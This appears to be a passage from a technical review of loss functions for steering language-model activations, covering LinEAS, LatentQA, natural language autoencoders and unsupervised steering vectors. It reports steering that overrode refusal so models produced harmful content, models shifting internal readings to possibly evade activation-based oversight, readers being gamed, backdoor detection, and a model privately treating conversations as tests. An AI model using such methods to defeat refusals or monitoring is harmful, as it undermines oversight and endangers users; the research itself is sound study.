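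Rodríguez and colleagues trained LinEAS for 1,000 steps on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from a collection of online comments. They had each model continue 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and answer 2,546 harder prompts from a second test, TET, and used a separate classifier to count the toxic outputs. To check for damage, they measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token.

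| Model and method | Toxic, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic, TET | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unedited | 4.00% | 13.39% | 53.03 | 14.79 |
| Difference in means, all layers | 0.80% | 2.44% | 26.86 | 23.52 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.60% | 7.76% | 52.43 | 14.78 |
| LinEAS | 0.73% | 4.02% | 52.22 | 15.46 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.83% | 3.47% | 52.56 | 15.38 |
| Qwen 1.5B, unedited | 3.00% | 23.09% | 60.95 | 13.67 |
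| Difference in means, all layers | 1.15% | 5.77% | 37.67 | 19.30 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.50% | 13.88% | 60.09 | 13.88 |
| LinEAS | 1.07% | 12.70% | 59.97 | 14.10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.07% | 7.94% | 60.78 | 13.70 |

LinEAS reduced Gemma's toxicity by a factor of 5.5 on the first test, from about 40 outputs in 1,000 to about 7, and by a factor of 3.3 on the second. Adding the difference in means at every layer also gave low toxicity, but only because it damaged the model so badly that it wrote nonsense, which is rarely toxic. Gemma's MMLU score dropped almost to the 25% that guessing would achieve. Adding the difference only at the middle layer didn't damage the model, but it didn't reduce toxicity on the first test either.

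The comparison with Linear-AcT is the most useful for judging the loss, because both methods use the same kind of map and the same distance. On Gemma, joint training more than halved the remaining toxicity on the first test and nearly halved it on the second. On the first test with Qwen 1.5B, the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Rodríguez and colleagues reported each method at the type of layer where it worked best, which gave LinEAS twice as many parameters on Gemma.

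The reinforcement-learning baseline had a large advantage because its reward came from the same classifier that later measured toxicity. It took 5,940 seconds to train, compared with 564 for LinEAS and 16 for Linear-AcT. Rodríguez and colleagues say that LinEAS matched or beat it on these two models. That is true of the first test, but on TET reinforcement learning did better on both models, by almost five percentage points for Qwen 1.5B. The abstract of the revised version more cautiously describes LinEAS as "becoming competitive" with methods that have such strong supervision.

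This is one of the few comparisons between an activation loss and a judge's reward, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The baseline also differed in what it trained, which was a low-rank update to the model's weights, whereas LinEAS trained maps on activations. Still, with 32 unpaired examples of each kind, an activation loss can achieve a good part of what a perfectly matched reward does.

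After 100 training steps, LinEAS had only a mild effect on Qwen 7B's toxicity, but at 10,000 steps it began to harm the model's general abilities. Rodríguez and colleagues attribute the harm to overfitting. With so few sentences, the maps can match chance features of the sample, such as the topics of the 32 non-toxic comments. The loss keeps falling as they do, so the number of steps has to be chosen by testing the model's behaviour.

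Joint training also made it easier to combine interventions. Rodríguez and colleagues trained separate maps to make Gemma 2 2B write about each of five subjects, including elephants and fishing. Used singly, the Linear-AcT maps worked slightly better, producing the subject in 82% of sentences, compared with 73% for LinEAS without the sparsity penalty. When they applied two maps one after the other, both subjects appeared in 1.3% of sentences with Linear-AcT and 19% with the sparse version of LinEAS. Asking the model for both subjects gave 17%. An edit that disturbs other coordinates less is easier to combine with a second edit, but 19% is still a low rate.

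### Image styles

Rodríguez and colleagues also applied the method to style, though only in pictures. They used DMD2, a model that generates an image from a text description in a single step, and trained maps for five styles: anime, art nouveau, cyberpunk, sketch and watercolour. Each style needed 32 source and 32 target prompts. After training, one can apply the map partially, with a strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

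$$T_\ell^{\lambda}(z) = (1-\lambda)\,z + \lambda\,T_\ell(z)$$

At a strength of 0.5, the rule "double and add 1" moves 0 to 0.5 and 2 to 3.5, halfway to their final values.

They scored style by comparing each steered image with a description of the style, using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, and scored content by comparing the steered image with the unsteered one. LinEAS scored 0.30 for style and Linear-AcT 0.29, with similar scores for content. Such a small difference is hard to interpret, so they also asked ten people to choose, in 1,000 comparisons, the image that best blended prompt and style while staying faithful to the original. People chose LinEAS 63.3% of the time, Linear-AcT 24.4%, and a method based on linear classifiers 12.4%.

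Ten participants is a small sample, but their preference is clear and doesn't rely on a model's judgement. The revised version's abstract describes the image results as removing and adding concepts, which is broader than style. Removing a pear from a picture is a different task from turning the picture into a watercolour.

The training may need less computation than these experiments used. Rodriguez, Klein and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps in *LinEAS*, but they say in the notes to their public code that 50 steps with a higher learning rate already work well for most image concepts.

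### A separate target for each prompt

A distributional loss leaves open which source prompt should end up where. If a researcher can say what the activation on each prompt ought to be, a simpler loss will do. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential paper on steering, built such targets by running each prompt in two versions, for example with an added instruction to be honest or dishonest. Let $v(x)$ be the difference between the two activations, $h(x)$ the original model's activation, and $h_\theta(x)$ the activation after training. The loss is

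$$\big\lVert h_\theta(x) - \big(h(x) + \alpha\, v(x)\big)\big\rVert_2$$

Gradient descent adjusts a low-rank update to the weights until the model's ordinary activation matches the shifted one. The model should then behave as if the instruction were present. No particular output token has to mark the behaviour, but the original model must already be able to follow the instruction. For a formal style, the two versions could hold the topic constant, with one asking for a formal reply and the other for a casual one.

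One can measure the mismatch by squared error, which depends on both the direction and the length of an activation, or by a cosine loss (one minus the cosine), which depends only on direction. With a target of (3, 4), the activation (6, 8) has a squared error of 25 and a cosine loss of 0, while (4, 3) has a squared error of 2 and a cosine loss of 0.04. The two losses therefore rank these activations in opposite orders.

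Which ranking is better depends on the purpose. Most transformers rescale an activation before each attention or MLP step uses it, which is a reason to compare directions. Cosine also keeps layers with large activations from dominating a sum over layers, as they probably do in Kim's loss. But length still matters, because the residual stream carries it forward, and a later addition changes the direction of a longer activation less.

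The choice of target matters more than the choice of distance. If every prompt has the same target, such as the average activation for formal text, both kinds of loss are lowest when all prompts have the same activation at that site, which would remove the information about what each prompt asks for. In the table above, setting both source values to the target average of 3 would give a squared error of zero from that average but leave a Wasserstein distance of 4. Adding a shift to each prompt's own activation, as *Representation Engineering* does, preserves the differences between prompts.

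Training weights can also make the original model's activations a less certain guide to behaviour. A loss measured at one layer sends no gradient to later layers, so they still respond to the activation as before. A loss that covers several layers can also change the layers in between, so the same activation may lead to different text. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is a reason for caution, because their models began to comply with harmful requests while the internal harmfulness scores hardly changed.

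### Retain terms on activations

None of these losses protects behaviour on unrelated prompts. RDO does so with a KL divergence between output probabilities. The alternative is to run the original and the edited model on the same ordinary prompts and penalise any difference between their activations. A simple form, with $a_\ell(x)$ for the original activation at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{a}_\ell(x)$ for the edited one, is

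$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_\ell \big\lVert \hat{a}_\ell(x_i) - a_\ell(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a penalty of this type to the LinEAS loss. They use three sets of prompts: a source set with the unwanted behaviour, a target set with the wanted one, and a control set that the intervention should not affect. They run the control prompts through both the original and the edited model, so they can compare each edited activation directly with its original and don't need a distance between distributions.

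A paired loss can detect changes that the Wasserstein distance misses. Suppose a coordinate is 0 on one control prompt and 2 on another, and the intervention swaps the two values. The Wasserstein distance is still zero because the set of values hasn't changed. The paired squared error is 4, which reflects the change in what the model computes for both prompts.

The method also learns when to intervene. At each layer, a gate $g_\ell$ estimates from a token's activation $t$ how much it resembles the source set, and the edit applies in that proportion:

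$$t' = \big(1 - g_\ell(t)\big)\,t + g_\ell(t)\,T_\ell(t)$$

With a gate value of 0.1, an edit that would move a coordinate from 2 to 5 moves it only to 2.3. In the basic version of the method, the gate is a linear classifier that separates source prompts from control prompts, and it can be attached to steering methods other than LinEAS. In the end-to-end version, the gate and the map are trained together. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that with the distributional loss alone, the gate learns values close to 1 for every token, and the method becomes ordinary LinEAS. This makes sense, since the distributional loss depends only on source prompts, which all need the edit. The retain term is needed to push the gate towards lower values where the edit is not wanted.

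They report that adding the gate to the steering methods consistently improves the trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving ability, and that the gate outperforms three other conditional steering methods.

If the target is broad, such as all non-toxic text, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use the target set itself as the control set, because text that is already acceptable shouldn't change. If the target is narrow, such as a particular kind of refusal, they recommend a separate and much wider control set, because otherwise the model may learn to refuse harmless requests. Kim's loss could take a similar term, computed on harmless prompts at the same downstream sites.

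An activation penalty and a KL penalty on the output can disagree. If an edit moves an activation along a direction that later layers ignore, the activation penalty rises, but the output stays the same and the KL divergence is zero. A tiny move along a direction to which later layers are very sensitive can change the output a lot while barely raising the activation penalty. KL therefore measures harm to behaviour more directly, at least on the texts in the retain set. The activation penalty is stricter, which can help because a change with no effect on those texts may still matter on others. It also restricts harmless edits, so it may weaken steering somewhat.

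### Written style

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure written style, and researchers have tested the distributional losses mainly on other things. In text, Rodríguez and colleagues measured toxicity and the presence of subjects such as football, which have a recognisable vocabulary. They mention earlier methods that steer formality, but one of these, by Liu and colleagues (2023), offers only a qualitative demonstration of combined control.

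Tran and colleagues made the most direct measurements. Because they added directions computed from averages, their result supports reading style from activations but not training with a loss defined on them. The ablation experiment in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* also involved no training, and RePS and BiPO used losses on the output.

A loss that captures style in images won't necessarily capture it in text. In an image network, the Gram matrix sums over positions, which removes the layout and much of the content. The corresponding sum over the tokens of a text would remove word order but not vocabulary, so a legal letter would still be recognisable as legal. The content confound described above for contrast sets therefore also applies to distributional losses. If the target texts are formal letters about contracts, the model that best matches their distribution is one that writes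 formally about contracts.

Averaging can also remove part of a text's style. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues average each prompt's activations over its tokens before comparing distributions, partly because it is often unclear which tokens make a sentence undesirable. After averaging, a passage with values of 2 and 2 along a formality direction looks the same as one with 0 and 4, although the first is evenly formal and the second switches between slang and very formal language. Each passage's Gram matrix would be different, because the sums of squares are 8 and 16.

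A convincing test would train the same maps on formal and casual texts about the same subjects, once with a distributional loss and once with an output loss such as RePS. Like the image experiments, it would then score style and content separately on new subjects. The scores would come from both human raters and a judge model.

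## Signals without a fixed direction: trained readers and maximal downstream change

Projection losses set a threshold along a direction in advance, and distributional losses set target values for the activations. Researchers have also tried losses that fix neither. One approach trains a separate model, a reader, to identify a property from activations, and uses the reader's output as the loss. Another searches, without specifying a behaviour, for the edit that changes later activations most, and people work out afterwards what the edit does.

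### From a classifier's score to an answer in words

The simplest reader is a linear classifier. From an activation $h$, it computes the probability $p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$ that a feature is present. If the loss is $-\log p$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_h(-\log p) = -(1-p)\,w$$

Gradient descent therefore always moves the activation along $w$, as a projection loss would, and only the size of the step varies. If $w^\top h + b$ is −2, then $p$ is 0.12 and the step is proportional to $0.88\,w$. At +2, the step is proportional to $0.12\,w$. The step shrinks gradually as $p$ rises, whereas with a hinge loss it drops to zero at a threshold.

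Replacing $w^\top h + b$ with a neural network $f(h)$ changes the gradient to $-(1-p)\nabla f(h)$, whose direction can vary with the activation rather than being fixed. Each new feature still needs its own labelled examples and classifier.

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained one reader for many features. The reader, called the decoder, is a language model that takes activations from the model under study (the target model) and answers questions about them in ordinary words. To make training data, they put an instruction, such as to imagine being a pirate, before an ordinary question, such as what colour the sky is. OpenAI's o1-preview then wrote questions and answers about the resulting behaviour, for example "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The decoder starts as a copy of the target model and learns to give the right answer from the target model's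 activations. The dataset has 16,732 examples covering goals, personas and facts stated in the prompt.

If the decoder received the activations on the instruction, it could learn to pick out the word "pirate" rather than detect implicit features. Pan and colleagues therefore sometimes gave it only the activations on the question about the sky. Attention has already carried information about the instruction into those activations, so the decoder can still do the task.

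In one test, the target model, Llama 3 8B, had a hidden instruction to impersonate one of 25 scientists. The decoder received only the activations on the user's messages, and GPT-4o matched its answers to the list of names. The matched name was correct 92% of the time, although none of the 25 scientists had appeared in the decoder's training. When a 1-billion-parameter model served as both target and decoder, accuracy was only 12%.

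### The gradient through the decoder

Let $\theta$ be the parameters to train, and let $H(\theta)$ be the target model's activations at layer 15 on a prompt, typically about 50 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. For a question $q$ and a wanted answer $a$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_D\big(a_t \mid H(\theta), q, a_{<t}\big)$$

where $p_D$ is the decoder's probability. A training step works as follows:

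1. The target model processes the prompt as far as layer 15.
2. The decoder processes a row of placeholder tokens followed by the question, with $H$ substituted for the placeholders at its layer 0.
3. The decoder assigns a probability to each token of the wanted answer, given the tokens before it.
4. Backpropagation through the decoder gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each activation $h_i$ in $H$.
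5. The chain rule carries this gradient back through the target model: $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_i (\partial h_i/\partial\theta)^\top\, \nabla_{h_i}\mathcal{L}$.

Pan and colleagues trained a low-rank update to the target model's weights in layers 0 to 15. One could instead stop at step 4 and adjust the activations directly, but running the model would then take more compute. The same loss could also train a steering vector or a feature map.

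The wanted answer is fixed in advance, so no sampling step blocks the gradient. Suppose the question is whether the assistant will refuse, and the wanted answer is "No". The loss is 1.61 if the decoder gives "No" a probability of 0.2, and 0.22 if it gives 0.8. This token loss is computed on the decoder's output instead of the target model's. The target model can word a refusal in many ways, but the decoder answers yes or no, so a single token can mark the behaviour.

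Wording becomes a problem again when the wanted answer is longer, because cross-entropy on "Like a pirate" penalises a decoder that would have answered "As a buccaneer would". Pan and colleagues reduced this problem by letting the decoder write the wanted answers. They gave the target model an instruction, such as to speak like a pirate, and had the decoder answer fifteen standard questions about the resulting activations, including one about overall tone and style. Training then made the same answers more likely on ordinary prompts without the instruction. RDO similarly takes its targets from the model's own text. Both methods first need a way to produce the behaviour, which here is an instruction that the target model follows.

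Pan and colleagues chose the layers by searching over 25 combinations. Feeding the activations into the decoder at layer 7 worked almost as well as layer 0. For steering, they got better results by reading each layer from 0 to 15 in turn, although they had trained the decoder only on activations from layer 15. The steering therefore depended on the decoder's answers about kinds of activations that were not in its training data.

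### Results of steering with the decoder

The most useful experiment for comparing losses tested for stereotypes with CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs that differ by a small edit. In each pair, only one sentence contains a stereotype. Pan and colleagues measured the average absolute difference in log-likelihood between the two sentences, and the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the stereotyped sentence a higher likelihood. For an unbiased model, the difference would be small and the percentage would be about 50%.

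| Method | Llama 3 8B, difference | Llama 3 8B, stereotype more likely | Gemma 3 4B, difference | Gemma 3 4B, stereotype more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.05 | 64.3% | 5.59 | 57.3% |
| Prompting | 3.95 | 67.9% | 8.44 | 50.8% |
| *Representation Engineering* | 4.38 | 61.5% | 7.88 | 56.9% |
| Cross-entropy on unbiased text | 4.61 | 64.5% | 5.28 | 58.3% |
| Preference loss | 3.82 | 61.7% | 5.57 | 51.2% |
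| LatentQA decoder | 3.70 | 60.9% | 5.07 | 47.6% |

The decoder loss gave the smallest difference on both models. Pan and colleagues report that on Llama it was the only method to improve both measures significantly. But its lead over the preference loss was small, at 0.12, and each figure has a margin of 0.09. On Gemma, the preference loss came closer to 50%.

The stronger argument for the decoder loss is that it needed only an instruction to avoid stereotypes and a set of ordinary prompts, whereas the two output losses used a set of 2,000 sequences, labelled as biased or unbiased, that closely resembles the test.

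A more flexible reader doesn't always steer better than a linear method, as an experiment on sentiment showed. When the goal was positive text, the decoder loss reached an average sentiment score of 2.83, barely above the 2.80 for prompting and well below the 3.19 for *Representation Engineering*. When the goal was negative text, where lower is better, it had the best score, 2.41, compared with 2.69 for prompting and 2.52 for *Representation Engineering*. Its outputs also had the most varied vocabulary in most comparisons.

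Pan and colleagues also tested whether the decoder loss could override refusal, by training Llama 3 8B towards the personas of malicious experts. They judged the replies by hand. All of the trained model's replies to 30 harmful requests contained harmful content, compared with none of the unmodified model's. But 87% of the trained model's replies to 30 harmless, open-ended requests also contained harmful content. An intervention on refusal alone should not change replies to harmless requests, so this training changed much more than refusal. The loss has no retain term to prevent such changes, and a question about a persona covers much besides refusal.

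### Satisfying the reader without the feature

The main objection to any reader-based loss is that training may change the reader's score without producing the feature. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the behaviour depends only on the first. On ordinary prompts, the activation is always (1, 1) when the feature is present and (0, 0) when it is absent. A classifier with the score $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ gives these activations 1 and −1, so it is perfectly accurate on ordinary prompts. But it also gives a score of 1 to (0, 2), where the feature is absent. If the second coordinate is easier to change, gradient descent will mostly change that one.

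A more flexible reader may capture the feature more accurately on ordinary activations, but it doesn't solve this problem, because a network with billions of parameters has many more ways for a small change in its input to alter its output.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder may hallucinate, since no one has a ground truth for what an activation contains. They argue that it couldn't read and steer so well if it were mostly hallucinating. The steering results are the better evidence because they come from the target model's outputs, not the decoder's. They show that the decoder's gradient was useful in these experiments, but not how far one can minimise the loss before the decoder's answers stop matching the target model's behaviour.

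It is also uncertain how well a reader works outside its training data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) notes that earlier decoders were trained narrowly and tested mainly on similar tasks, such as new examples of the same kind of user attribute. It trains decoders on more varied questions and tests them on tasks very different from the training data. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists generalisation among LatentQA's technical challenges. The problem is more serious when the reader provides a loss than when it gives a one-off reading, because training on that loss moves the activations away from those the reader was trained on.

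One useful check is to score the finished responses, as Kim did with StrongREJECT. Another is to train a second reader on different data and leave that reader out of the loss. If the first reader's confidence that the feature is present keeps rising while the second reader's output stays the same, the training has probably exploited a weakness of the first.

### Readings as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a reader's score can replace the judge's score as the reward. The gradient doesn't have to pass through the reader, and a linear classifier takes far less compute to run than a judge model.

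The result depends on which model's activations the reader uses. If they come from the model in training, the reward can rise because the activations change, even if the text stays much the same. If the reader instead uses activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the finished response, the score depends only on the prompt and the response, so the model in training can raise its reward only by writing something different. It might still learn to write text that misleads the reader, but people can notice this by reading the text.

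The frozen copy cannot be used to train features that never show in the text, such as unspoken recognition of harm, even though these were the strongest reason for using activations. This limitation doesn't matter for refusal or style, because both are visible in a response.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained readers without question-and-answer labels. A natural language autoencoder has two parts. A verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a text description $z$, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. The reward for the verbaliser is

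$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. A description earns a high reward if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. This is an internal quantity used as a reward, but it trains the reader and leaves the target model alone.

The trained autoencoders explain 60 to 80% of the variance in activations. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average activation. The descriptions usually get the general theme right but can contain false details. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king whom the text doesn't mention.

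So far, these autoencoders appear to have been used to read activations rather than to train models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found signs that the model represented some conversations as tests without mentioning this in its replies. They also used them for steering, mainly to check that the descriptions were causally connected to the output. For a rhyming couplet that the model would normally end with "rabbit", they edited the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation at one token. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

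The verbaliser can't easily supply a differentiable loss, because it samples its description token by token. A researcher could use its text as a reward, but the false details would add error. Another option is to write a description of the wanted activation, use the reconstructor to turn it into a target, and train an intervention to reduce the distance to that target. A sentence such as "the reply will be formal" would then replace the contrast sets. The steering experiment is modest evidence that such targets can influence behaviour, but its success rate of about half suggests that they would be imprecise.

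### Shifting activations while the text stays fixed

The objection to readers holds only if a reading can change without a matching change in what the model writes. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, showed, using prompts alone, that this can happen in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models.

They began with first-person sentences that describe morally acceptable or unacceptable actions. At a given layer, they averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens and projected the average onto an axis, such as the direction of a linear classifier for morality. Sentences with projections above the median got the label 1, and the others got 0. The model then received a prompt with up to 256 labelled sentences, followed by an instruction to imitate one of the labels.

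In one condition, the model wrote a new sentence. In the other, the researchers supplied the sentence, drawn at random without regard to the label. Any systematic difference between the projections for the two labels must then come from the instruction and the examples, since the wording doesn't depend on the label. Li and colleagues measured the difference with Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_0}{s}$$

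where $\bar{a}_1$ and $\bar{a}_0$ are the average projections under the two instructions and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. If the averages are 3 and 1 and the standard deviation is 2, then $d$ is 1. For normally distributed projections, that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76. A $d$ of 0.2 corresponds to 0.56, which is close to chance.

The projections shifted in the requested direction even when the text was fixed. This shift was much smaller than when the model wrote its own sentence, and it was close to zero in early layers. It generally grew with depth and model size, and was larger in Llama than in Qwen. Much of the control, though not all of it, therefore came from the choice of words.

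The shift was not very specific to the chosen axis. Li and colleagues compared the effect on that axis with the average effect on other axes. The ratio was above 1 for the directions along which activations vary most, up to the 32nd, and below 1 for the 128th and later ones. With fixed text, the ratios were lower. For the morality axis, the effect grew up to the layer used to define the axis, then levelled off, and dropped sharply at the last layer. A reader in the middle of the network could therefore detect a change that largely disappears before the model computes its output. The results also suggest that models might be able to evade oversight that relies on reading activations.

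These experiments show that the reading along an axis with a clear meaning can change while the text stays the same. They don't show that training on a reader's score would produce the same separation, because the text was fixed by design and the model could not behave differently. In the fine-tuning experiment by Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, behaviour changed but the reading hardly did.

### Training for maximal downstream change

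A reader needs a question, and a contrast set needs two groups of prompts. Mack (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, used neither. The method adds a vector $\theta$ at an early layer and trains it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. Let $Z_{i,t}(\theta)$ be the later activation on prompt $i$ at token position $t$, and $Z_{i,t}(0)$ the same activation without the vector. The objective is

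$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = R}\; \sum_i \Big(\sum_t \big\lVert Z_{i,t}(\theta) - Z_{i,t}(0)\big\rVert^p\Big)^{1/q}$$

The exponent $p$ controls how the change spreads over tokens. Suppose one vector changes two tokens by 3 each, and another changes them by 4 and 1. With $p = 2$ and $q = 1$, the even change scores higher, at 18 compared with 17. With $p = 4$, the concentrated change scores higher, at 257 compared with 162. Mack suggests $p = 2$ as a default, with the vector at layer 8 and the measurement eight layers before the end.

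The norm $R$ must be fixed, because otherwise the vector could usually increase the objective by growing. The text stays much the same if $R$ is too small and turns into gibberish if $R$ is too large. For most prompts that Mack tried, some value in between produced fluent text that differed in meaning from the original.

In Mack's experience, random vectors usually led only to a rewording of the original reply or to no change, and no choice of length made them produce meaningfully different text. This is a subjective impression from experiments, not a measured comparison, but there is a simple reason to expect it. For small $\theta$, the change in the later activations is approximately $J\theta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the later activations with respect to the earlier one. Suppose that in a space of 4,096 dimensions $J$ stretches one direction by a factor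 of 30 and preserves lengths in all the others. A vector of length $R$ along the stretched direction produces a change of $30R$, while a random vector of the same length typically produces a change of about $1.1R$ because only a tiny component of it lies along that direction.

People identify the behaviours only after training, by reading the outputs and labelling the vectors. Mack trained 32 perpendicular vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, using a single request for dangerous instructions that the model normally refuses. Most only changed the wording of the refusal. Two made the model treat the request as a question about a fantasy game, and two made it comply. Subtracting one of the last two made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoes, which suggests the vector affects refusal in general and not only on the training prompt. In another experiment, a vector trained on one arithmetic prompt made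 the small model Qwen-1.8B write out its reasoning, and accuracy on other problems of the same kind rose from 11% to 63%.

All 32 vectors came from the same objective, which contains nothing about refusal. It can therefore produce candidates but can't train a chosen behaviour, and two useful vectors out of 32 is a low yield for someone looking specifically for refusal. Mack suggests using the method to learn what kinds of behaviour steering can bring out before building a contrast set for one of them. This could also help with the problem RDO faces when a model always refuses and so provides no examples of compliance.

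Mack argues that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length must be important, because later computations evidently use it. The effect does show that the network responds to the vector, but not that ordinary prompts ever produce it, and Mack allows that some vectors may be meaningful only on unusual inputs. The best evidence that the method can find behaviours already in a model comes from backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and activated by a trigger. Mack detected backdoors with vectors trained on a single prompt that didn't contain the trigger, though the method failed on subtler backdoors.

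### Jacobians and the number of solutions

Under the approximation $J\theta$, with $p = 2$ and $q = 1$, the short vector that changes the later activations most is the leading right singular vector of $J$, the direction that $J$ stretches most. Computing it doesn't require many steps of gradient ascent. Mack tried something equivalent on Qwen-1.8B, taking the leading eigenvectors of the objective's second-derivative matrix at $\theta = 0$. For these exponents that matrix is $2J^\top J$, summed over the tokens, so its eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of $J$. These vectors produced no interesting behaviour at any length. The interesting behaviours appear with larger vectors, for which the linear approximation no longer holds.

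A method from 2026 nevertheless uses the Jacobian to find steering vectors. Its ranking against Mack's method depends on whether one scores the first token of the reply or the whole response. Kazei's experiments showed that first-token scores can be unreliable for refusal, so whole-response scores are the better guide to which method changes behaviour more.

Neither method finds a unique answer. Mack's two vectors that led to compliance are perpendicular by design, but they cause similar changes later in the network. The cosine similarity of those changes is 0.52 across all tokens and 0.87 at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. The average over all pairs of the 32 vectors is 0.25. Different edits at an early layer can therefore lead to a similar state by the time the model begins to reply.

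A follow-up post reports more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that each make a model write code. A small shared component along a single "write code" direction is unlikely to explain this. The squared components of 800 perpendicular unit vectors along any one direction add up to at most 1, so a typical component is no larger than $1/\sqrt{800}$, or about 0.035. If the network responded only in proportion to that component, a typical vector would have to be about 28 times as long as one pointing straight along the direction to have the same effect. Unless the vectors are that long, many separate directions must lead to the same behaviour, or the network must respond to them in a strongly non-linear way.

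Two training runs can produce perpendicular vectors that cause the same behaviour, so a low cosine similarity between the vectors doesn't prove that their mechanisms differ. Comparing the changes they cause in later layers, and then the responses, is more informative.
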